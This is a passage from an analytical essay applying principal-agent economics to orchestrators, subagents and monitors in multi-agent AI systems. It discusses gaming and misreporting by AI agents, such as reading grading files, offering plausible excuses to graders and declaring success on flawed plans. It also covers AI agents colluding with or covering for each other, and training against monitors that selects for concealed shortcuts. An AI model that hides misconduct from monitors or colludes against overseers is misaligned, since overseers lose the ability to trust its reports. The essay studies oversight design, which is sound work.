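The principal learns what the projects are worth with probability E, and the agent does so with probability *e*. Both find it costly to raise these probabilities. Her favourite project is worth B to her and his is worth *b* to him. If she is informed, she chooses her favourite, from which he gets a fraction β of *b* on average. If only he is informed, he proposes his favourite, and she gets a fraction α of B. Before the cost of his search, he can expect

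Eβb + (1 − E)eb

His search affects only the second term, so its marginal value to him is (1 − E)b. That value falls as she is informed more often.

Suppose the agent's costs lead him to choose *e* = 1 − E, and let B = 10 and α = 0.8. The principal then expects 10 · [E + 0.8 · (1 − E)²] before subtracting her own costs.

| Chance that the principal is informed | Chance that the agent is informed | Her expected profit | Her profit if he were always informed |
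|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 25% | 75% | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| 50% | 50% | 7.0 | 9.0 |
| 75% | 25% | 8.0 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 10% | 9.1 | 9.8 |

If the agent's search didn't depend on hers, she would always gain from being better informed. With these figures, she has to be informed more than 75% of the time to do better than she would knowing nothing, even before counting the cost of her knowledge.

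The agent may also withhold information from the principal. If he has information that would make her own investigation easier, he shares it only if β is greater than *e*, meaning that he gets more from the project she would pick than he expects from being left to propose his own. Her right to overrule him may therefore lead him to tell her less when their aims differ a lot.

Aghion and Tirole suggest several ways for a supervisor to limit her own interference. She can give up the formal right to decide, or build a reputation for stepping in only on important matters. She can also take on so many subordinates that she has no time to interfere. In their model, the best firm size always leaves her overloaded in this way.

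They limit the claim to the search for good projects when nobody knows in advance what those are. When both sides already know what counts as wrong, as with embezzlement or cheating on taxes, more checking unambiguously makes the agent behave better. In the database migration, "never delete before a verified copy exists" is a rule of this type. Choosing how to restructure an unfamiliar application is closer to the search for a good project.

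### Effort moves to what the principal measures

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom gave another reason for caution in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). Most jobs include several tasks, and some are easier to measure than others. If putting more effort into one task makes effort on another harder, rewarding the measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured one.

Suppose an employee copies records and also checks them. He is content to work 10 hours for a fixed salary and doesn't mind how he divides them. His work is worth 2√(c · k) to the company, where *c* is the hours of copying and *k* the hours of checking. If the company asks for an even split, it gets 2√(5 · 5) = 10. If it can measure only the copying and adds a small bonus for each hour of it, he spends all 10 hours copying, and the work is worth nothing because nobody has checked it. A bonus large enough to make him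 work 14 hours would still produce nothing of value. Holmström and Milgrom show that a fixed wage can be best in such a case, even if the company can measure one of the tasks perfectly.

They also suggest dividing jobs so that one person does the tasks that are easy to measure and another does those that are hard to measure. An orchestrator that assigns copying and checking to different subagents does something similar, although it still needs a way to judge the checking.

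*Learning-by-Shirking* (2018) points out that an agent may be unsure at first which aspects of his job the principal monitors more closely, and may find out privately over time. He can then neglect the others.

An agent can also put effort into inflating its measured performance. *Learning from Manipulable Signals* (2020) models a principal who decides how long to continue with an agent without knowing whether the agent's project is worth the investment. An agent with a bad project can artificially boost its apparent performance. Waiting longer may not expose the bad project, because the principal's willingness to wait also makes a good reputation more valuable to the agent. If both become very patient at comparable rates, the agent with the bad project boosts its performance with almost full intensity, and the principal ends up as though she had received no information.

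### Three field experiments

The models show what can happen, but we need evidence to know what does happen. Benjamin Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) tested two ways of supervising road building in 608 Indonesian villages. Ethan Bernstein's *The Transparency Paradox* (2012) tested the effect of hiding production lines from managers in a Chinese mobile phone factory. Bandiera, Best, Khan and Prat's *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (2021) studied about 600 officials who buy supplies for government offices in Punjab, Pakistan.

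| Experiment | What the supervisor could see | What the researchers changed | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olken | Government auditors saw the accounts and the building site. Villagers saw the work in their own village. | Some villages learned beforehand that an audit was certain, instead of having a 4% chance of one. In others, hundreds of residents got invitations to meetings where officials had to account for the money. | Audits reduced missing spending by about 8 percentage points. Invitations had little effect on average. |
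| Bernstein | Managers could see every worker on the open factory floor. With a curtain in the way, they had mainly the output figures. | Curtains around four production lines for about five months | Output on those lines rose by 10% to 15%. |
| Bandiera and colleagues | A government accounting office saw the paperwork for each purchase and could hold up payment. | Some officials got more freedom from that office, some got bonuses for good value, and some got both. | More freedom reduced prices by 9% with no loss of quality. Bonuses had little effect on average. |

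Olken measured theft independently of the audits. Engineers dug samples from the finished roads to estimate how much material was in them, and researchers surveyed local prices and wages. Olken compared the estimated cost with what each village had reported. In villages that weren't certain to be audited, over a quarter of the reported spending was missing.

The audits worked as Aghion and Tirole would expect, since everyone knew that stealing from the road budget was wrong. The villagers knew more about local conditions than the auditors but made less difference. Inviting them reduced missing wages, which the workers among them would have lost personally. It did not reduce the theft of materials, where the benefit of speaking up is spread over the whole village and it is hard to tell how much gravel lies under a finished surface. Anonymous comment forms, which some villages also received,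 helped when schools handed them out but did little when neighbourhood heads did, probably because officials had more influence over the neighbourhood heads.

The audits also led officials to give more of the project jobs to relatives, which fits the multitask model because auditors find it harder to object to such hiring than to missing stone. The officials' total gain still fell, so the jobs didn't make up for everything they had stopped stealing.

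In Bernstein's factory, students worked on the lines without the managers knowing that they were also observers. The students found that workers used faster methods of their own but switched to the official ones when a manager came near. The workers did this because explaining an unofficial method to every passing manager took time and being seen using one was risky, not because they were hiding laziness. This resembles Prat's conformity, because a worker who follows the official method looks competent whether or not it is the best. Managers could still see the output figures, but not the methods that normally produced them.

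Only four lines had curtains, all in one factory, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The curtains also reduced distractions and interruptions, which could explain part of the gain even if the workers had not cared about being observed. Workers inside a curtain could still see one another, so better methods could spread within the line.

The Punjab experiment bears most directly on who should have authority. The accounting office checked whether each purchase had the right documents. The researchers limited which documents it could demand and made it easier for officials to make small purchases without involving it first. They compared prices for the same standard goods, such as paper and toner. The extra freedom lowered prices most where the accounting office tended to hold back approvals until the end of the financial year. Where the office approved purchases promptly, the extra freedom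 made little difference, but bonuses did reduce prices.

An official who overpays for paper can still submit perfect paperwork, so the accounting office could check the file and miss the waste. The researchers could see it because they had prices from many offices. Comparing agents was more useful here than inspecting each one more closely, and it didn't require anyone to approve each purchase in advance.

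None of the three experiments varied whether the supervisor knew an overall plan. The Indonesian auditors examined one village at a time, and they helped because they had expertise and were independent of the officials. The managers in Bernstein's factory probably knew the production plan better than the workers did, but they didn't know the faster methods. Central supervision did best where the supervisor could recognise wrongdoing from the evidence it had, and worse where the people doing the work knew more about how to do it and the supervisor could interfere.

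### From careers to training

A subagent that exists for one task has no career to protect, and the orchestrator can easily replace it. Taken literally, Crémer's and Prat's models therefore barely apply to a subagent during a single run, unless it has acquired goals that extend beyond the run.

Reinforcement learning provides a closer parallel. Developers have a model attempt many tasks, score each attempt and adjust the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The score often comes from an automated grader, which may be a simple program or another AI model. If the score depends on what a monitor approves, training makes the model more likely to do whatever the monitor approves, even if the model doesn't want approval.

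The four models don't apply equally well to training. Crémer's commitment problem mostly disappears, because a developer can write the scoring rule in advance and a program will apply it even in sympathetic cases. The problem can return if the grader is a language model that reads explanations. If such a grader gives a failed attempt a better score because the subagent explains that the network was down, training rewards plausible excuses as well as success. The grader then has the same problem as Crémer's principal, who forgives a failure once she thinks she understands it.

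Prat's distinction between results and actions helps in deciding what to score. Scoring every step may reward an agent for looking competent, for example by running many checks and then ignoring their output. Scoring only the result avoids this. But Prat assumes that the principal observes the true consequence, so scoring only the result gives no protection when the result is easy to fake. AI agents can sometimes fake it, for instance by reading the files used for grading, as some did in the experiments of Bühler and colleagues.

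In Aghion and Tirole's model, the agent searches less because the principal overrules him so often. A subagent won't necessarily become discouraged within a single run, but training could produce a similar effect. If the score depends on the final answer and the orchestrator replaces the subagent's answer with its own in half of the runs, a careful search scores no higher than a careless one in those runs. This halves the average score advantage of careful search, which matches the factor (1 − E) in the model. Developers could avoid this by scoring the subagent's own answer before the orchestrator changes it.

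Holmström and Milgrom's result applies most directly to AI models, because training improves what the score measures and can sacrifice anything else that competes with it. A model also makes so many attempts that it may learn to exploit gaps in the grader that no employee would have had time to find, much like the agent in *Learning-by-Shirking* who discovers which parts of the job the principal doesn't watch.

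### Training against a monitor

Researchers worry that a model trained against a monitor will learn to hide misconduct instead of giving it up. Both changes reduce the number of alarms, so researchers can't tell from a score based on alarms which one happened.

Suppose an honest attempt at a task scores 8 and one that takes a forbidden shortcut scores 10. The developer subtracts 5 whenever the monitor raises an alarm. The monitor catches an open shortcut 80% of the time, so the shortcut scores 10 − 0.8 · 5 = 6 on average, and training moves the model away from it. But if the model happens to try a concealed version that the monitor catches only 10% of the time, that version scores 9.5 on average, and training favours it over honest work. The same monitor then catches 10% of shortcuts instead of 80%.

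A larger penalty may not solve the problem. With no false alarms, the penalty would have to be above 20 for honest work to earn more than the concealed shortcut. If the monitor also flagged 5% of honest attempts, the penalty would have to be above 40. If honest and concealed attempts set off alarms equally often, no penalty would be enough. Training has the same limit as every test, because a monitor that can't distinguish two kinds of behaviour can't be used to train a model to prefer one of them.

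Giving the monitor the global plan makes concealment harder, but it doesn't remove the pressure to conceal. In the earlier deletion example, the monitor with the plan recognised faulty subagents by their early deletions. If developers trained the subagents against that monitor, the faulty ones might learn to delete early no more often than sound ones. That would be an improvement if early deletion were the only danger. But if the faulty subagents were also copying customer data to an outsider, the training would remove the sign the monitor used to identify them without stopping the copying.

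A developer who uses a monitor in training therefore needs another way to check whether behaviour has improved. Olken could trust his result because the engineers who measured the roads were separate from the auditors whom the officials feared. For AI agents, the equivalent is a monitor or inspections whose verdicts never affect the training score. Developers can easily lose this separation by accident if they keep discarding versions of a model that the independent monitor flags, because this also selects for versions that evade it, although much more slowly than training would.

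The same concern applies to a model's written reasoning, often called its chain of thought. This reasoning can be valuable evidence. In the Hugging Face incident, METR's investigators found reasoning in which agents had written that the attack was outside their task. If a grader penalised such sentences, training could remove them without stopping the conduct. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that it hides the chain of thought from automated graders so that the score can't directly reward reasoning that merely looks good.

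Grading only a model's actions doesn't guarantee honest reasoning, because the same model produces the reasoning and the visible answer, and training on one may affect the other. It also loses a training signal, because the grader can't penalise an attempt in which the model planned something forbidden but failed to carry it out.

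## Should the agent that wrote the plan also supervise it?

In a design like Anthropic's, the orchestrator supervises by default, because it wrote the plan and the subagents report to it. A company could instead have a separate reviewer supervise them. Economists have studied a similar choice that business owners face between dealing with workers directly and relying on a manager who may have reasons to hide what he knows.

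### What the planner knows

An orchestrator knows things about its plan that it never wrote down. Suppose the copying subagent in the database migration uses a slow export tool when a faster one is available. An outsider might call this a fault, but the orchestrator remembers ruling out the faster tool because it garbles accented names. The orchestrator also knows that the application relies on the old customer numbers, so it can recognise that a subagent renumbering the customers is about to break the application. It also knows why each subtask exists. In Ritchie and colleagues' example, the agent reviewing contracts lost sight of its subtask's purpose and missed a renewal due the following week.

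The orchestrator could write all this down for a reviewer, but that takes tokens and some of it would get lost. *Incentives in Hierarchies* (Mookherjee, 2009), a survey of economic models of management, mentions psychology experiments in which information deteriorated as it passed along a chain of people, although each person thought they had passed on everything important. The orchestrator can also act on a problem at once by rewriting a prompt or starting another subagent.

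### A plan without a check

Now suppose the orchestrator forgets that somebody has to check the copy, and writes this plan:

- copy → adapt the application
- adapt the application → delete

The copying subagent runs the export tool as instructed. The tool skips 400 unreadable records without giving an error, and the subagent truthfully reports that the export finished. The next subagent adapts the application and tests it on a few hundred customers, none of whom are among the missing. The deletion subagent waits for both to finish, then empties the old tables, and the company loses the 400 records. Every subagent followed its prompt and the subtasks ran in the planned order, so the orchestrator finds nothing wrong when it compares the work with the plan, and it reports success.

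Knowing this plan makes a supervisor less likely to catch the fault. In the earlier deletion example, learning that a deletion was due lowered the probability that the subagent was faulty from 9% to 2%. That conclusion about the subagent was correct, but here the fault is in the plan.

The orchestrator can reread its plan, but the gaps in a finished plan are the ones it missed while writing. Say it forgets the check in 10% of migrations. If it forgets at random and rereading catches nine cases in ten, 1% of plans still lack the check. If the underlying model never thinks of silent export errors in this kind of job, rereading catches nothing and the figure stays at 10%. (A different model may share the same blind spot.)

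The orchestrator also depends on the subagents' reports. The report "The export finished" is true, but it gives the orchestrator no reason to read the full record or count the rows, either of which would reveal the problem.

Finally, the orchestrator may have an incentive to judge its own plan favorably. If developers train it on whether users accept the result, declaring success earns more reward than admitting the plan was bad, unless the user discovers the problem.

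### Supervisors who hide evidence

In 1986 the economist Jean Tirole published a model of what happens when a supervisor and the agent who does the work gain by deceiving the principal above them. As Mookherjee explains, output depends on the agent's effort and on whether conditions are easy or hard. The agent knows the conditions, but the principal sees only the output. When conditions are easy, the agent can slack off, produce only what hard work would have produced in hard conditions, and claim that conditions were hard. To prevent this, the principal has to pay the agent extra when conditions are easy.

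The supervisor sometimes finds proof of what the conditions were, which he can hide but not forge. If the proof shows that conditions were easy, the principal no longer needs to pay the agent extra, so the agent would be willing to pay the supervisor to hide it.

Let G be what the agent gains if the evidence stays hidden, and *k* the share of any side payment that reaches the supervisor. Some of the payment may be lost because the two have to conceal it, or because the agent pays in favours that are worth less to the supervisor than they cost the agent. The agent will pay at most G, so the supervisor can get at most *k*G for his silence, and the principal has to offer him at least that much to obtain the evidence. If G is 100 and *k* is 0.6, she can pay the supervisor 60 and save the 100 she would have paid the agent, which leaves her 40 better off than without the evidence.

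The principal can also reduce the reward she has to pay by giving the agent less to protect. Halving G reduces it to 30, but also weakens the agent's incentive to work. Her cost also depends on the supervisor's attitude to risk. If he finds proof in one job out of ten, a reward of 60 adds 6 per job to his average pay. A supervisor who doesn't mind risk would accept a salary 6 lower, so the threat of collusion would cost the principal nothing. A cautious supervisor wants compensation for the uncertainty. *Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* (2004) uses this dislike of risk to explain why side payments are costly, and finds that the cost varies with what is at stake, so *k* is unlikely to be a constant.

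The damage also depends on what kind of evidence the supervisor has. *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies* (Kessler, 2000) shows that collusion adds no cost in a model where the supervisor monitors effort and reports hard evidence. A log written by the operating system is close to hard evidence, since an orchestrator without access to the log can't alter it. The orchestrator's own summary of the log is much softer evidence. Collusion is also possible without hiding evidence. In *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006), the agent can pay the supervisor to stop monitoring altogether. Similarly, an orchestrator that never opens a subagent's record has no evidence to hide.

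*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985), an earlier working paper, gives an example closer to an orchestrator. A worker makes parts, some of them faulty, and an engineer tests a sample and reports to the owner, who sees only that the parts have arrived. If the engineer gets a fixed salary and no side payments, he has no reason to lie, and the owner learns everything he knows. But if the engineer signs his own contract first and then sets the worker's terms, the two do best if he reports few faults and they split the reward. The owner then learns nothing from the engineer, whatever she pays him. She does better if she can observe something related to the parts' quality and tie the engineer's pay to it, which gives him a reason to be strict.

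An orchestrator also sets its subagents' terms after it has accepted the task. If the orchestrator has a stake in the outcome, a company that sees only the message "migration complete" is in the same position as the owner. The company could get its own evidence of quality by counting the customers in the new database.

Tirole cites the sociologist Michel Crozier as evidence that supervisors side with workers. Crozier found it very hard to get information from foremen in France's state tobacco monopoly about their own workshops. Tirole argues that long relationships make collusion easier, which may be why organisations use outside consultants and move civil servants between posts. He also expects organisations to respond to collusion by relying on impersonal rules. *Preventing Collusion through Discretion* (2011) argues instead for giving middle managers more discretion, claiming that they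 then collude less with their workers.

### What AI systems could exchange

An orchestrator could reward a subagent for not reporting a flaw in the plan. AI agents don't usually have money to offer each other, but the orchestrator could give the subagent a good evaluation, extra computing time or wider permissions. A subagent that exists for ten minutes would usually have little use for these rewards, though.

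A shared score is a more likely problem because it makes a bargain unnecessary. If developers score the whole team on whether the user accepts the migration, hiding the missing records benefits every member. We can add this to Tirole's calculation by supposing that the orchestrator itself loses 50 when it admits that its plan failed. The principal then has to offer at least 50 + 60 = 110 for evidence that saves her only 100, so she is better off looking for the evidence elsewhere. Agents may also help each other without payment, as some did in the Hugging Face incident.

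A supervisor might also be lenient because the work resembles its own. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) compared AI judges' verdicts with people's. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and Claude v1 gave its own about 25% more. GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself, and Zheng and colleagues considered their data too limited to establish a bias. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) trained models to recognise their own text, and found that the better a model became at this, the more it preferred its own text. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that AI judges also favour models whose mistakes resemble their own, even after allowing for how accurate those models are.

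These experiments used models that are now old, and the judges rated finished answers rather than how a subagent behaved while carrying out a plan. A model may also prefer its own answer because that answer is better. The results are still a reason to avoid using one model as orchestrator, subagent and sole judge, though they don't show how large the bias would be today.

### When delegation costs the principal nothing

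If a principal could gather and process all information for free, she would never gain by delegating decisions to a manager. She could ask everyone what they know and then issue the same instructions the manager would have issued. This result, called the Revelation Principle, assumes that she can commit to her rules in advance and that the others don't collude. In 1995 Melumad, Mookherjee and Reichelstein worked out when delegating would leave her no worse off.

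An invented example shows how she could lose. A job is worth $100 to a company. The subcontractor's cost is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, and only he knows what it is.

| Arrangement | Price offered to the subcontractor | Chance that he accepts | Company's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company deals with him directly | $50 | 50% | $25.00 |
| A manager deals with him, and the company sees only whether the job gets done | $25 | 25% | $12.50 |
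| A manager deals with him, and the company also sees the price | $50 | 50% | $25.00 |

In the second row, the company pays the manager a fixed $50 for a finished job, which is the best sum it can choose. The manager wants a margin too, so he offers the subcontractor only $25. Both keep their payments low to protect their own profit, so the job gets done half as often.

In the third row, the company refunds what the manager pays the subcontractor and gives the manager 10% of the difference between that price and $100. His average share is now largest when he offers $50, which is also the best offer for the company. He earns $2.50 on average, which the company recovers by charging him $2.50 in advance.

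The managers in the 1995 result also do some of the work themselves, at a cost only they know. Mookherjee gives these conditions for delegation to cost nothing:

- The company agrees terms with the manager before he deals with the subcontractor.
- The company observes the overall result, and either what the manager pays the subcontractor or how much of the work the manager does himself.
- The manager doesn't mind risk and can bear a loss.

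The timing matters because a manager who already knew the subcontractor's cost was $80 would refuse to pay the fee. The manager must be able to bear a loss because he forfeits the $2.50 whenever the subcontractor declines.

The arrangement would break down if the manager and subcontractor colluded. The manager could report a price of $90 for a subcontractor who would have accepted $50. His own share would drop by $4, but the subcontractor would have an extra $40 to split with him.

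The conditions about losses and fees mean little for software, but the condition about observation is still useful. Even in this favourable case, the principal has to see more than the final result. For the migration, the company would count the records in the new database and also inspect either the prompts and resources the orchestrator gave its subagents or the work it did itself.

Delegation can even help if the manager knows the workers' costs and the principal doesn't. Mookherjee reports that, under particular assumptions about those costs, the principal does better with such a manager than without one if the workers' contributions complement each other, and worse if they are close substitutes. A manager in charge of two rival suppliers has no reason to let them undercut each other. Copying the records and adapting the application are complements, so an orchestrator is a natural manager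 for both. If a company has asked three subagents for competing designs, it has more reason to hear from each directly.

### A model of supervisory AI agents

Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, applies this kind of economics to a designer who chooses how many AI agents to use and how to reward them. The designer sees a single measure of the team's output, which equals the agents' combined effort plus a random error. Each agent gets a fixed payment and a bonus *b* for every unit of measured output. As in Holmström's model, the size of the bonus is a compromise between incentive and risk. (Ray interprets an AI agent's dislike of risk as the danger that a low payoff exhausts its budget and shuts it down.) With *n* identical agents, the best bonus is

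b = q / (1 + r · c · σ² · G(n))

Here *q* is the value of a unit of output, *r* the agents' dislike of risk, and *c* their cost of effort. The variance of the error is σ²G(n), which grows faster than the size of the team. Suppose G(n) = n² and r · c · σ² rises from 0.01 to 0.04 because the work becomes harder to measure.

| | Team size | Bonus as a share of *q* | Profit (first row = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
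| Before | 10 | 50% | 100 |
| After, with the same team | 10 | 20% | 40 |
| After, with the best team size | 5 | 50% | 50 |

The designer does best to halve the team and keep the bonus the same. Ray's main finding is that the designer should adjust the team's size, rather than its incentives, when circumstances change. This holds exactly only if G is a power of *n*, such as n². For other functions, the best bonus also changes, but by less than it would if the team's size were fixed.

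Ray then adds a supervisory AI agent that spends resources on reducing the measurement error. It does this because its own pay also depends on the noisy measure. The workers' bonus stays constant under the same condition as before, but the supervisor's bonus rises with the square root of the team size. When measurement gets worse, the designer therefore cuts the supervisor's bonus along with the team. (One passage in the paper has the two bonuses the wrong way round, but the equations are clear.)

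In the model, total profit is also higher when good supervisors are paired with good workers. Suppose again that G(n) = n², that a good supervisor has half the monitoring cost of a poor one, and that good workers have half the effort cost of poor ones. If a poor supervisor with poor workers earns a profit of 1, a good supervisor with poor workers earns 2, a poor supervisor with good workers earns 8, and a good supervisor with good workers earns 16. Pairing good with good and poor with poor therefore earns 16 + 1 = 17, while mixing them earns 8 + 2 = 10. This is because a better supervisor makes a larger team worthwhile, and enlarging a team adds more profit when its members are good.

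That advice maximises output, but a company that mainly fears a rare disaster might want its best supervisor watching its weakest subagents. The paper is also purely theoretical, and its results depend on agents responding to rewards, which is doubtful for subagents. Ray acknowledges that real agents differ from one another and that the constant bonus would probably not hold exactly if the model included those differences.

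A more serious limit for choosing between a planner and a separate reviewer is that the supervisor only reduces random error. It never reports falsely, colludes with the workers or measures the wrong thing. A faulty plan causes error in a consistent direction, and measuring more precisely against that plan wouldn't remove it.

### Repairs that hide a decline

An honest and careful supervisor can still conceal a problem by fixing it. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calls this masking. If an agent gets a share *s* of its work right and a corrector repairs a share *c* of the errors, the share of delivered work that is right is

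s + (1 − s) · c

Suppose the orchestrator repairs 90% of the copying subagent's errors. If the subagent gets 90% of its batches right, the company receives 99% correct batches. If the subagent's accuracy falls to 60%, the company still receives 96%. The subagent's accuracy has dropped 30 points, but the delivered work has dropped only 3, and someone who judges the subagent by the delivered work might even give it more freedom. If the orchestrator later becomes too busy to make repairs, only 60% of the batches the company receives will be correct.

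The hidden decline also increases the amount of review needed. Azevedo considers a target of 80% correct work and a corrector that repairs 65% of the errors in the work it reviews. If the agent is right 55% of the time, the corrector has to review at least 85% of the agent's output. By the same formula, reviewing 51% would have been enough when the agent was right 70% of the time.

Azevedo measures masking by dividing the corrected success rate by the uncorrected one. In the paper's example, the rates are 0.90 and 0.667, and Azevedo takes the ratio of 1.35 to mean that the agent looks 35% more competent than it is. This overstates the effect, because the agent's true skill in the example is 0.80, and the lower figure comes from a formula that discounts old evidence towards zero. Using the true skill, the ratio is 0.94/0.80, or about 1.18. The paper's evidence comes from simulations and one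 partly reconstructed workflow, so we don't know how much masking occurs in real systems, but the arithmetic behind it holds wherever somebody repairs work before anyone else scores it.

The remedy is to base trust on uncorrected work. The orchestrator can keep making repairs as long as the system saves each subagent's first attempt and someone scores it. The orchestrator's first plans need the same treatment, because an orchestrator that revises its plan after every setback, as Li and colleagues' system can, may finish most jobs while its first plans get steadily worse. When the planner supervises itself, there is no outside record of this decline unless the system keeps the original plans.

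### A separate reviewer with the original goal

A separate reviewer with only the plan would not have saved the 400 records, because the plan didn't call for a check and the reviewer wouldn't have noticed that one was missing. A reviewer with only the goal might well ask whether all the customers had arrived, but it might also object to the slow export tool, and it wouldn't know when the deletion was due. A reviewer with both can compare the plan with the goal before any subagent starts work, when a correction means changing only a few lines of text.

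The goal has to reach the reviewer in the company's own words. If the orchestrator summarises it as "copy the tables, adapt the application and delete the old data", the summary leaves out the same thing as the plan. It probably also helps if the reviewer reads the goal and lists what must be true before the deletion, and only then opens the plan. For similar reasons, Anthropic advises getting an unbiased analysis from a subagent that has not seen the earlier discussion.

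Whether the review is worthwhile depends on how large a loss a flawed plan could cause. Suppose 5% of plans lack a necessary check, and the reviewer notices 60% of these cases. If the missing check would lead to a loss of 100, the review prevents an average loss of 3 per job. If the review costs 0.5 and the reviewer wrongly objects to 10% of sound plans at a cost of 1 each, the total cost is about 0.6 per job, so the review is worthwhile. If the worst outcome is a badly drafted email that costs 2 to fix, the review prevents an average loss of only 0.06 and isn't worthwhile.

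The reviewer also needs some independence. Tirole's analysis supports short assignments and a reviewer that gains nothing when the job finishes, and the experiments on self-preference support using a different model from the orchestrator's. Even then, the reviewer may be careless. Mookherjee mentions 1993 work by Kofman and Lawarrée in which external auditors check internal auditors who may be colluding with the workers. A company could similarly have a person or another model repeat a random sample of the reviews.

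This suggests splitting the supervision. The orchestrator is well placed to handle routine problems, such as a subagent misunderstanding its prompt, because it knows the reasons behind the plan and most of these mistakes are reversible. The separate reviewer should approve the plan and be able to delay irreversible steps. Before the deletion, it could count the records in both databases itself and find 100,000 in one and 99,600 in the other.

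## When does a central monitor become a bottleneck?

Counting the customers in two databases takes seconds and only has to be done once during the migration. But if a single monitor must approve every action of every subagent, the subagents can't work faster than the monitor can review their actions.

### Waiting for approval

Suppose the subagents together submit *r* actions a minute, and the monitor can review *m* a minute on average. Actions arrive at random, and the length of a review varies at random too. Let W be the average number of minutes from submission to approval, and L the average number of actions waiting or under review. A new action finds L others in the system on average. Each of them takes another 1/m of a minute, and so does the new action's own review, so

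W = (L + 1)/m

While one action spends W minutes in the system, another rW arrive, so L = rW. Combining the two equations gives

W = 1/(m − r)

If the monitor can review 60 actions a minute and each subagent submits 2, the averages are as follows.

| Subagents | Actions submitted per minute | Average time to approval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 1.5 seconds |
| 20 | 40 | 3 seconds |
| 25 | 50 | 6 seconds |
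| 29 | 58 | 30 seconds |
| 30 or more | 60 or more | Grows without limit |

With 20 subagents, the monitor is idle a third of the time. Adding nine more to use that idle time makes every action take ten times as long.

The last row assumes that subagents keep submitting actions at the same rate. If each one waits for approval before continuing, the backlog can't grow forever because the subagents slow down. With 60 of them, the monitor still approves 60 actions a minute, so each subagent completes one action a minute instead of two and spends about half its time waiting.

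A company that won't accept the delay can let subagents act first and have the monitor review their actions later. With 40 subagents, 80 actions arrive each minute and the monitor reviews 60. After eight hours, it has 9,600 unreviewed actions and is almost three hours behind, which is too late to stop a deletion. The company can also have the monitor review only a sample, which in this example is at most three in four actions, and leave the rest unchecked.

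If each action can be judged alone, adding monitors avoids this choice, because two monitors can each take half of the subagents. Checking for faults that involve several subagents is harder to divide. In the earlier example of two subagents with a backup each, neither monitor would see the fault if one read only A's record and the other only B's. Comparing every pair of subagents takes 190 comparisons for 20 subagents and 780 for 40, so doubling the team roughly quadruples the work.

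The company can assign each whole job to one monitor, which keeps A and B together. This works only if separate jobs stay separate, and they didn't in the Hugging Face incident.

### Thirty thousand agents at once

Automated review can run at a large scale, as it does at Anthropic. In September 2026, the company disclosed that its main internal platform ran about 30,000 research and engineering agents at any given moment in August. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that a monitor screens every action before the agent carries it out. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the screening usually takes seconds.

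The monitor analysed more than a billion decisions that month, or about 370 a second. Anthropic would have needed about 1,700 people working full time to review them at one second each. The monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in the month.

A second system examines agents' activity afterwards. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases reach a person. Anthropic says it designed the monitoring to catch both immediate threats and behaviour that develops gradually across several agents.

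These numbers show that a company can screen single actions on a very large scale, but they don't show how many bad actions the screening misses. The monitor blocked only 0.002% of all decisions, so it can't have blocked many good actions. That could be because it is accurate or because it is lenient.

The cost of such screening varies. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, cite a finding by Anthropic that real-time classifiers of model outputs can add over 20% to the cost of running a model. Apollo Research, which sells a monitor for coding agents, claims in *Announcing Watcher Live* that its product adds 3% to 5%, catches 93% of severe failures and wrongly flags under 1% of harmless actions. Even a false alarm rate of 0.5% would wrongly flag about 5 million actions in a month as busy as Anthropic's August.

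The Decoder reports that human code review has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic, and connects this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process speeds up when only part of it gets faster. If writing a program takes eight hours and reviewing it takes two, agents that write ten times as fast cut the total from 10 hours to 2.8. Even if writing took no time, the review would still take two hours, so the whole process can be at most five times as fast.

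### Loss through layers

An overloaded manager usually gets deputies, who pass on what seems important. In 1967 the economist Oliver Williamson used the information lost at each level to explain why firms can't grow indefinitely. If every level passes on 90% of what matters, four levels together pass on about 66% (0.9⁴).

A hierarchy with fewer levels loses less information, but each supervisor has more to read. Covering 30,000 agents takes four levels if each supervisor has 14 subordinates, or two if each has 175. With two levels, 81% of the information gets through, but only if supervisors can keep up with 175 subordinates as well as with 14.

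The same arithmetic applies to a series of filters. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* explains that AI companies test their monitors with synthetic attacks, transcripts written to contain harmful actions. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but not how often the transcripts pass the later filters and reach a human reviewer. If the first monitor flags 90% of attacks and two further filters each keep 90% of the attacks they receive, human reviewers see about 73% of attacks.

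Multiplying the percentages assumes that each level loses a random tenth. If all the filters look for the same warning signs, a case that passes the first will probably pass the others too, so the total loss is smaller, but the same type of case goes missing every time.

AI systems have one advantage over Williamson's firms, where a manager can't replay what a worker saw. A summary of a subagent's work can link to the original record, but the link only helps if something in the summary gives the reader a reason to follow it.

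### Sending up only the exceptions

Luis Garicano's 2000 model of how firms organise knowledge shows how layers can help. Workers learn to solve the common problems and pass the rest to specialists, who learn to solve rarer ones. The specialists don't need to know everything that happens below them, and they spend their time on the cases where it is most useful.

If subagents settle 90% of their actions themselves, each submits 0.2 actions a minute to the monitor instead of 2. The monitor can then serve 290 subagents with the same 30-second wait it had with 29.

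The arrangement depends on the worker recognising when a problem is beyond him, which a subagent may fail to do. An early deletion looks routine to the deletion subagent. When the export tool skips 400 records without an error, the copying subagent has nothing to report. In the backup example, even a subagent with perfect knowledge of its own work couldn't recognise the exception. A subagent that is hiding something won't report it either.

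There is some evidence on how well a model can pick out cases for review. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes a system in which Anthropic's model Claude assesses each conversation just after replying. One version of the model flagged 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a costlier classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a reported false alarm rate of 1%.

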